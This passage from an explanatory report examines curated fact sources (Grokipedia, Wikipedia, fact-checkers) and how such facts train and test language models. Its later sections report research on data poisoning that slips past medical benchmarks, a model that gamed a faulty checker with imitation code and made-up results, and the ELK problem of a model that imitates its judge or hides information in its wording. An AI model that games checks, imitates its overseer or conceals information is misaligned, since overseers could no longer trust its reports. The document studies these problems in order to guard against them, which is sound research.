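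Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates differences rather than favouring a party. But if half the Democrats' biographies sound more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, the two encyclopedias match somewhere among the Democrats, so a politician in the exact centre would probably sound more conservative on Grokipedia.

Bill Adair, the journalist who created PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, including an award he never won. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had none. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because Grok finds details in obscure places and Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work (Adair 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

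Corrections are the weakest part of the system. Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. Files released the day before mentioned him several times.

DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages for *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026) and found no decision on a suggested edit for more than three months after late April. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including one to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. After a mass rewrite in March, the site also showed many previously approved edits as rejected, even where the article still contained them.

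Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September, according to Adair. During the freeze, readers could see the pending suggestions but had no other way to fix an article. Errors in Grokipedia can also spread through AI systems that cite it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

### Truth as a condition of sale

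The US government has also begun to set terms for AI systems. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The White House budget office issued guidance that December on writing these conditions into contracts.

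Most curators would accept that definition, but it doesn't specify a source for deciding what is true, and the government that wrote it also runs the CDC. If an official asks a model about vaccines and autism, the answer "vaccines do not cause autism" matches the scientific consensus but contradicts the CDC's rewritten page. The seller has to guess whether the customer will judge truthfulness by the consensus or by the CDC page, and may find it safest to make the model's answers vague.

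### New evidence or new judges

A fair test of any challenge is whether the original judges would have had to change their answer after seeing the critics' findings. Croatian Wikipedia's critics pass easily, because the historical record of Jasenovac contradicted the article regardless of who was in charge. Adair also passes, because anyone can check whether he won the award.

Kennedy's new panel fails the test if its members reached different conclusions from the same studies. Zuckerberg's announcement also fails, because it identified no wrong verdict that a fact-checker could correct. In both cases, other people gained the power to decide without anyone showing that the old answers were mistaken. The studies of slant partly pass, because they give Wikipedia's editors a reason to reread certain biographies but don't identify particular sentences to fix.

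Competition may prompt people to reread articles. Leung and Strumpf, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that people edited a page more after Grokipedia published its own version. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more, though extra editing does not by itself show that the articles became more accurate.

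## How curated facts are used to train and test language models

The US government requires the AI models it buys to be "truth-seeking" but doesn't name a source of truth, so developers have to choose one themselves. Curated facts reach a language model by four main routes, and Wikipedia turns up in all of them:

| Route | Curators often used | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight in the first stage of training | Wikipedia, books | Footnotes, dates, disputes on discussion pages |
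| Question sets with fixed answers | Wikipedia, academic and industry sources | Certainty grades, rival answers, the date when an answer was correct |
| Rewards for claims that match a reference | Wikipedia, selected websites | Attribution, rival answers |
| Lookup while answering | Wikipedia, search results | Anything outside the retrieved passage |

### Extra weight for reference text

In the first stage of training, a model processes enormous amounts of text and learns to predict the next word. Developers can give a source extra weight by repeating it. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI had about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia and 410 billion from a filtered copy of the web. Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the collection but 3% of the text the model trained on. On average, the model went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times and through less than half of the web text.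 Leading developers now rarely publish these figures, so outsiders can't tell how much weight Wikipedia still gets.

Developers usually strip out footnotes and formatting before training. A sentence such as "the official inquiry concluded that corroded cables caused the collapse" still carries its attribution in the training text, but the model may learn only to associate the collapse with corroded cables, and later state the cause as a plain fact.

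Repeating a fact also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists. In one example, the description could fit Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, except that this physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still choose Einstein because so much text links him with relativity.

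Across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are very common in training text. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the tests measured the models' answers and didn't examine their training text.

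### Question sets with fixed answers

The simplest way to test a model's knowledge is to ask it questions and compare its replies with an answer key. In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a well-known test with 4,326 short factual questions. Google researchers found wrong answers and near-duplicates in it, and in 2025 they published a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions called SimpleQA Verified.

A newer test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions on 42 topics from "authoritative academic and industry sources". In October 2026, the company dropped questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version has 3,000 private questions.

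Anyone who writes an answer key acts as a curator, and these corrections show that the job is hard even for short questions. It gets harder when the evidence is uncertain. In the earlier example of an invented nausea drug, the more generous reviewer concluded that the drug *probably* reduces nausea. If the question is "Does the drug reduce nausea?" and the answer in the key is "yes", the key leaves out that uncertainty. A question about a town's population needs a date, or the right answer will change with the next census.

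Question writers can avoid these problems by choosing facts with one short, stable answer, but then the test measures little about how a model handles disputed claims. If the answer key comes from Wikipedia, a high score partly reflects how well the model remembers Wikipedia.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer such as a biography can be partly right, so an answer key is not much use for grading it. FActScore, introduced in 2023, instead split a text into small claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. It labeled each claim either "supported" or "not supported", so a false claim counted the same as one that Wikipedia didn't mention.

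Researchers have since developed methods that change what claims are checked against and which verdicts they can receive. SAFE checks claims with Google Search, and VeriScore distinguishes claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the evidence doesn't cover. VeriFastScore is faster but returns to two verdicts.

Developers can use the same scoring to train a model. Suppose they ask it about Anna Vell, the invented composer from the section on Wikidata:

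1. The model answers: "Anna Vell was a composer. She was born in Graz on 3 May 1712, taught the harpsichord and died in 1770."
2. A second model splits this answer into five claims.
3. A checking model compares each claim with the reference:

| Claim | What the reference contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vell was a composer | The same | Supported |
| She was born in Graz | Born in Linz | Contradicted |
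| She was born on 3 May 1712 | The same | Supported |
| She taught the harpsichord | Nothing about teaching | Unverifiable |
| She died in 1770 | The same | Supported |

4. The software turns the verdicts into a score. One common choice is precision:

precision = supported / (supported + contradicted) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

5. The model writes several other answers to the same question, and the software scores those too. If their average is 60%, this answer did better than usual, so the training program adjusts the model to make answers like it more likely.

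Precision leaves out unverifiable claims. If the reference doesn't mention Vell's teaching, a model trained on precision could invent any number of details about it without losing points. Developers could instead divide the number of supported claims by all five, which gives 60%. That would discourage invention, but also true statements that the reference leaves out. With either score, the model could get 100% by writing only "Anna Vell was a composer", so developers also need to reward detail.

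The checker can also be too strict about disputes. If the reference is Wikidata's simplified export, which lacks the biographical dictionary's date for Vell's birth, a model that wrote "born around 1710" would lose a point even though a respectable source gives that date.

### LLMpedia: 98% or 68%?

The choice of score made a very large difference in an experiment by Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*. They had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about subjects linked from its own articles. They chose this method because question sets cover only what their writers thought to ask.

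A second model extracted up to ten claims from each gpt-5-mini article and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, and the other 30.5% were unverifiable. The precision formula excludes unverifiable claims, so gpt-5-mini's accuracy came out at about 98%.

The 68% figure is probably too harsh as a measure of truth. The checker looked only at each subject's own Wikipedia article, so it would have missed a fact about a composer that appears only in the article on her teacher. Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects. For those, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims.

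The true share of false claims could be higher than 1.2%. A person reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of those the checker had marked "supported" or "unverifiable". That is good agreement, but "supported" claims were so common that even a low error rate among them matters. If one in 33 of them were actually false, the share of false claims would rise from 1.2% to about 3.3%.

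### TruthRL and the value of "I don't know"

A model that gets a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise scores best by always guessing. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. Their questions had short, fixed answers, so they could score each reply as a whole instead of splitting it into claims.

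Suppose a model's answer to a question has probability p of being right. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so it beats "I don't know" only if p is above one half. Under a two-level reward, which gives −1 for everything except a correct answer, guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

The training method, called GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. Here are the rewards for four answers, of which one is right:

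| Answer | Two-level reward | Compared with average | Three-level reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

GRPO then divides each difference by the spread of the group's rewards and makes above-average answers more likely. With two reward levels, it discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. With three, it slightly encourages "I don't know" here because most of the model's attempts at this question were wrong. If the other three answers had all been right, "I don't know" would have scored below average and GRPO would have discouraged it.

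Wei and colleagues tested this on four question sets, three of them built largely from Wikipedia. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta:

| Lookup | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None added | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
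| Yes | Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it didn't produce the most right answers. With lookup, the two-level model got 7.8 points more right and 28.9 points more wrong. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about 27% as much harm as a right answer did good, which might be true in a pub quiz but is unlikely to be true of medical advice.

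On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, the three-level model with lookup still got slightly more questions wrong (15.9%) than right (15.0%), and declined to answer the rest.

### Wikipedia's text or the model's own

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that training a model on its own writing, with the doubtful claims removed, often makes it more accurate than training it on verified text does.

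The experiment used three small models and three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. Some versions of each model trained on Wikipedia's text, and others trained on text that the model itself had written about the same subjects. The researchers filtered the model-written text to keep either the claims that Wikipedia supported or the claims that the model seemed to "believe". To estimate belief, they used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

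Each model then wrote about new subjects, and an automatic checker measured the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. These figures are averages across the three models:

| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.9% | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| Wikipedia | 41.3% | 27.2% | 49.9% |
| Own text, keeping what Wikipedia supports | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
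| Own text, keeping what the model "believes" | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

Two of the three models did worse on plots after training on Wikipedia than with no extra training. A likely reason is that Wikipedia contains many facts the models hadn't learned well. Training them to state those facts anyway may teach them to make confident claims about things they haven't learned. Earlier studies found a similar effect in short answers.

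These results still depended on a curator. The probe learned to recognise true claims from examples checked against Wikipedia, and the final scores were also based on Wikipedia. Some of the improvement over the untrained models came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to 10 or 11. The trained versions were much closer in length to one another, so the comparison between kinds of training text is fairer.

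A model's confidence is also a worse guide in some languages. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages to measure how often a model was more confident in a true statement than in a false one, with 0.5 being chance. Their method scored 0.78 in English but only 0.60 in Thai and 0.58 in Hindi. It estimates confidence from the probabilities a model gives to words, not from a probe, so probes might do better. A developer who filtered Hindi text by the model's confidence could easily keep many false claims.

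### Lookup while answering

A model can also search for relevant passages and use them to write its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets the model use facts that changed after its training ended and name its source so that a reader can check it.

The information the model receives depends on which passage the search returns. Cochrane's review of exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome has a 2024 publication date, but its last search for trials was in 2014. If the passage contains only the conclusion and the publication date, the model gets no indication that the evidence is a decade older. The search may also return a fact-checker's rating without the article that explains it.

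Wei and colleagues found that with lookup, the untrained Llama model gave more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, because it also declined fewer questions. Another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gained much more, as its right answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6% and its wrong ones fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. After training with the three-level reward, both models gave more right answers with lookup than without it, so a good source is more useful to a model that has also learned when not to answer.

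### Where models stand in late 2026

Artificial Analysis tests models without lookup and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each one:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It leaves out correct answers, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

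Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results from late October. The company also publishes an overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures show roughly how each model dealt with the whole test:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly correct or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
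| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of these three models, but about one in five of its answers graded right or wrong was wrong, compared with about one in 13 for Carbon and one in 25 for Argon. Either Gemini model would be safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Claude.

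OpenAI's models have improved a great deal, though not steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the revised questions. GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy of any model, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

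When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best overall score was 4.8. Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the questions changed, but the company had removed questions that were too easy, which should have made the test harder.

Companies that want a high ranking still have a reason to put knowledge ahead of avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall index of model ability and gives avoiding hallucination 5%.

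## What errors in a fact set do to a model trained on it

Researchers have found errors even in the answer keys of tests with short factual questions, such as SimpleQA. These errors limit how well a truthful model can score.

### The highest score a truthful model can get

Suppose an anchor, a curated set of facts that developers treat as true, contains answers to 1,000 questions, and 50 of those answers are wrong. When scored against the anchor, a model that answers every question correctly gets 95%, because it disagrees with the 50 wrong answers, while a model that copies the curator's answers, including the errors, gets 100%.

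In general, if a share e of the anchor's answers is wrong, a fully truthful model scores 1 − e. A model with a higher score, s, must have matched some of the wrong answers. The smallest share of the errors it can have reproduced is:

(s − (1 − e)) / e

With e = 5% and a score of 97%, the model has given at least (0.97 − 0.95) / 0.05, or 40%, of the curator's wrong answers, which is 20 of the 50. The number is higher if the model also missed some of the right answers. If it missed ten, it must have given 30 of the wrong ones to reach 97%.

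Lower scores are ambiguous in a different way. A model that scores 90% on 1,000 questions may have matched 900 correct answers in the key and answered the 50 faulty questions truthfully, which makes it right 95% of the time. Or it may have matched 850 correct answers and all 50 wrong ones, which makes it right only 85% of the time.

Errors like these have distorted results in word sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning of a word a writer intended, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a savings bank. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that once systems passed 90%, mistakes in the test's labels determined how they ranked. Frontier language models gained ten points as researchers corrected the labels. Older systems, which had learned from a labelled collection of texts, gained barely one point from one round of those corrections. The researchers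 then had a frontier model relabel those training texts and retrained three of the older systems, changing nothing else. The three systems' scores rose by several points, so bad training labels had been partly holding them back.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

A model can memorise a curator's mistakes or learn the pattern behind them. Suppose a fact set contains 50 wrong dates of birth. If they are typing mistakes, knowing 49 of them does not help a model predict the fiftieth. If they are all Russian dates that the curator left in the Julian calendar, a model can learn from a few examples to give Julian dates of birth for Russians born before 1918, and will then do so for people who were not in the training set.

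A score above 1 − e on new questions therefore suggests that the errors follow a pattern, or that the model picked up the same mistakes elsewhere. The second explanation is quite plausible, because question writers and the developers who assemble training text both often use Wikipedia.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares the effects of scattered and systematic errors. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. He then measured the share of probability each model gave to the correct solution, out of all the solutions that could have appeared. A score of 50% means the model has no preference for the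 correct solution.

| Model size | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 3.08 billion parameters | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The models modestly preferred the truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had names swapped consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

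These models are tiny by current standards, and half of their training data was false, a far higher share than in any reputable curator's fact set. Models preferred the truth over one consistent false rule that was built differently from the others, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results. The frequency of each version in the training data also matters. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 90% of pairs. An anchor with 5% errors would not make a model prefer false answers overall, but it could on a subject where every source repeats the same mistake.

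### What wrong rewards do

Developers also use anchors to reward answers, and here too random errors do less damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a small model to write short programs while reversing the test results at random. If the results for a question are reversed with probability p, training pushes the model the wrong way that often, and the average push is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 20%, the average push is 60% as strong but still in the right direction.

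With 20% of the results reversed, the model scored within one point of a model trained on correct results, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. At 40% it did substantially worse. But an anchor's errors stay the same, while Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up in training, so a result that was wrong once would usually be right the next time.

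Persistent errors can do much more harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that made predictable mistakes. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model changed its format and learned almost as well, but later. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy stalled below the normal level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen.

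A wrong answer in an anchor combines the two kinds of mistake, because it rejects the truth and rewards a falsehood.

The harm a wrong answer in a fact set does depends on whether the model would ever give that answer by itself, a distinction that *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) also draws. In GRPO training, if none of the model's attempts at a question matches the wrong answer, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If one does match, training makes that mistake more likely. Popular misconceptions are therefore the worst errors for a fact set to contain, since they probably appeared many times in the model's earlier training data.

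Some researchers had reported that models learn mathematics nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one of these training sets and found that about 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Once those were removed, a model trained on the remaining answers scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers. A model trained with 10% wrong answers scored 1.5% lower. Training on random numbers instead of answers left the model worse than before training, so scattered errors are tolerable only when enough right answers outweigh them.

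Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes people had made. They took 600 examples from a well-known set of database questions and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The original data were unusually bad, but they are a better guide to a curator's mistakes than errors a computer inserts at random.

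### Saying what is true, or what the curator would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published in December by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, describes a deeper problem with training on human answers. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The owners therefore train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases where they are sure of the answer.

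Two ways of answering do equally well in those cases. Christiano and colleagues call them the "direct translator," which reports what the system has inferred about the diamond, and the "human simulator," which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases the owners most need to know about.

A model trained on a fact set can likewise learn to say what the curator would say instead of what is true, with the curator in the place of the person watching the video. Both policies earn the same reward on every question the curator got right, but imitating the curator earns more where the curator made a mistake that a model can learn to predict. Removing every mistake would only make the rewards equal, as Astral Codex Ten's explainer *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, and the model might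 still learn to imitate the curator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since proved a version of this mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If the judge makes learnable mistakes in training, every model that does as well as possible on the training objective, whatever the circumstances, will imitate the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. The second result assumes that the training method does not favor some models over others that perform equally well, so it does not cover methods that do, for example by selecting models based partly on how they reach their answers.

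### Replies and later tests

Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic about dealing with mistakes in the training answers. They suggested penalising a model only when people are confident that its answer is wrong, and training a second AI to point out reasons for doubt. They also said that if an honest model needs 10,000 examples to learn from, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000. Even Wikipedia's drug information, which the German study found to be 99.7% accurate, had an error rate of about 30 in 10,000.

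They thought the tie was harder to break. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes but described how each main family of proposals could fail. One popular idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, because true answers should contain useful information. But a model could hide that information in its choice of words while giving false answers. The center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so a proposal could fail its test and still work on real models.

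A more practical objection is that imitating the curator may be harder for a model than telling the truth. A model trained on a wide range of text may already have learned the right answers, but it would have to learn the curator's mistakes as well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) offers some support. It trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones and found that the strong models copied some of the mistakes, though larger models copied fewer. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained this way still do worse than models trained on true answers.

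The 2023 result may also be too encouraging about human curators. The paper notes that its strong models had never been trained specifically to imitate weak models, but language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. A model trained on Wikipedia many times over can already predict well what a Wikipedia article would say.

Another approach is to look for the truth inside the model instead of relying on its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then trained probes to pick out the true answers from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also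 found that probes generalise reasonably well from limited examples.

These results are promising, but the "quirky" models had learned the right answers, because they gave them whenever Bob was absent. A probe cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. Training a probe also requires statements that someone has labeled true or false. The Wikipedia-trained probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* could have learned to detect agreement with Wikipedia instead of truth.

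A newer proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model on judgments of varying quality and tells it how good each judge is. For a fact set, developers might label some answers as a quick check by one person and others as the verdict of an expert panel. They then ask the model to answer as an ideal judge would. No ideal judge exists to provide examples, so the model has to extrapolate from the best real ones and could reproduce mistakes that they all share.

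### When the facts go out of date

A copied fact set becomes less accurate as facts change. Suppose 2% of its answers are wrong on the day a developer copies it, and 5% of the right answers go out of date each year. After two years, 0.98 × 0.95², or about 88%, are still right. A model that gives the correct current answers would score 88% against that copy, while one that gives the answers that were correct on the day of copying would score 98%.

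These errors are systematic, because the anchor always gives the older answer. Models also tend towards older answers without an anchor. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 questions whose answers change from year to year. Its training text ran to 2022, but its answers mostly matched the facts from around 2019, probably because the web contains more text about a given year once a few years have passed.

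Wikipedia's editors can take years to correct citations to retracted papers, so even a new copy of Wikipedia contains some claims that rely on retracted research.

### Planted falsehoods

Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood can put it where developers collect training text. Falsehoods planted this way are usually coordinated and consistent, and Krestnikov's models failed to filter out errors of that kind.

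Even a small share of false text in a training set may make a model more harmful. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation and found that the model became more likely to make harmful medical errors. It still did as well on standard medical tests as a model trained on clean text, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the difference.

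Curated facts can help defend against planted claims: Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content in models' answers by screening them against a curated database of medical relationships. But planted claims can get into curated sources too, as the hoaxes that survived for years on Wikipedia show, and they are more dangerous there because developers give those sources extra weight.

### AI text in the curated source

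If editors use a model to write entries and developers then train the next model on those entries, mistakes can circulate. Suppose people get 2% of entries wrong. A model repeats whatever errors were in the last edition and adds new ones in another 3% of the entries it writes. If models write a share a of each new edition and nobody corrects anything, the error rate settles at about:

2% + 3% × a / (1 − a)

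The error rate is 2.3% if models write 10% of the entries, 5% if they write half, and 29% if they write 90%. Under these assumptions, a little AI text does little harm, but errors build up quickly once people write only a small part of the source. In practice, editors correct mistakes, which would keep the rate lower, though they may find fluent AI-written errors harder to spot.

Wikipedia had relatively little AI-written text when researchers measured it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that AI detectors flagged more than 5% of the new English articles created in August 2024. The same detectors wrongly flagged 1% of older articles. Wikipedia's editors have since restricted AI writing. AI already writes a much larger share of Community Notes, and all of Grokipedia.

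Errors also become harder to detect when a model's output enters the sources used to check it. If a model invents a composer's birthplace and an editor copies it into an encyclopedia, a checker that later compares the model's answer with the encyclopedia will mark the answer as supported.

### Pooling several curators

Taking the average or majority answer from several curators works well if their mistakes are independent. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with measurements that software extracts from scientific papers, explains that independent sources outvote a random error, but a wrong value can spread through a chain of citations until most sources repeat it. No purely statistical check can then distinguish it from the correct value.

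For numerical estimates, statisticians can calculate how much pooling helps. Suppose n curators are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. Averaging their estimates reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this number of fully independent curators would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | Five curators are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
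|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With r = 0.5, five curators are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. Adding one curator who uses different evidence is better than adding several who read the same newspapers. The formula is only a rough guide for true-or-false claims, and calculating r requires knowing which claims in at least a sample are true.

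Developers can reduce the problem by recording where each claim came from and counting curators who rely on the same evidence as one source. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* adds that errors tend to cluster by paper, by period and by how the software extracted the number, so these records also help predict which values are wrong.

### Grades and dates

Developers could train a model on degrees of confidence instead of yes or no. If Cochrane's reviewers think a drug *probably* reduces nausea, the target might be 75% instead of 100%. A common penalty for a model that states probability q when the target is g is (g − q)². This is smallest when q = g, so the model learns to express the curator's uncertainty.

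A model trained on a fact set also learns the curator's overconfidence. If claims labelled 90% hold up only 70% of the time, a model that copies the labels perfectly will be overconfident by 20 points. Developers should set the target confidence for each grade by how often claims with that grade have held up, rather than by the grade's name. That is difficult for Cochrane's lower grades, since findings rated "very low" lasted about as often as those rated "moderate". Physicists' error bars are easier to correct because researchers have counted how often the bars were too narrow.

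Adding dates is the simplest remedy for outdated facts and probably the most neglected. "The town had 41,000 people at the 2021 census" stays true after the population changes, unlike "the town has 41,000 people". A model trained on the dated sentence can match the fact set without learning to present old facts as current. The date has to be that of the evidence, because a recent publication date can make an old review look new. Zhao and colleagues found that further training could also move a model towards more recent knowledge. When they trained Llama 2 to answer as of 2022, its performance on that year's answers improved by up to 62%.

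### Attribution and abstention

Attributing verdicts to their curators resolves part of the conflict between truth and imitation. If a developer asks "What did PolitiFact rate this claim?", PolitiFact's rating is the correct answer even when the rating was wrong. The model can learn what curators have said without learning that they are always right. Developers still have to train it to say whether the claim is true.

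A respected source can also make a falsehood more persuasive. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with requests that contained a false statement. In one version, a student asked for study materials and mentioned where the statement came from. The models objected less often when the source was a textbook than when it was a friend. Trusting textbooks more is usually sensible, but the models objected more often when asked directly whether the statements were true, so they had failed to use knowledge they had.

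Abstention, or declining to answer, works best where the reference source has no relevant information. But Saeed and Razniewski's LLMpedia results suggest that Wikipedia could confirm or contradict only about 39% of a model's claims when claims about subjects without an article are included in the total. A model that declined to answer about the rest would withhold many true claims that other sources support.

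Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance does little about the curator's own mistakes. A model that has learned those mistakes well will be confident that its answer matches the anchor, so it will have no reason to abstain. It would help more if developers dropped disputed claims from the anchor, or stopped penalising either answer to them, much as Christiano and colleagues suggested. But the model would then get less practice with the questions on which people most need careful answers.

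### Who would judge whether an AI is truthful?

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that society should set standards of truthfulness for AI systems and create institutions to enforce them. Laws against fraud and perjury depend partly on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI system. The paper therefore proposes that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Some institutions would test systems before release, and others would judge complaints about statements made after release.

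The case for such bodies is strongest where users cannot check answers themselves. A patient who asks about a drug has no practical way to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one, and a company has little reason to publish its own model's mistakes. The negligence standard also excuses errors that were reasonable at the time, such as repeating a well-supported finding the week before a large trial overturned it.

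But these institutions would need some way to decide what is false, and if they relied on a curator, their judgments would have the same limit as any other test. If a model correctly contradicted an official fact set, its developer would have to prove the official answer wrong or retrain the model to repeat it, and retraining would usually be cheaper. An appeals process that considered new evidence would reduce the pressure to retrain, provided it resolved disputes faster than Cochrane has resolved some complaints.

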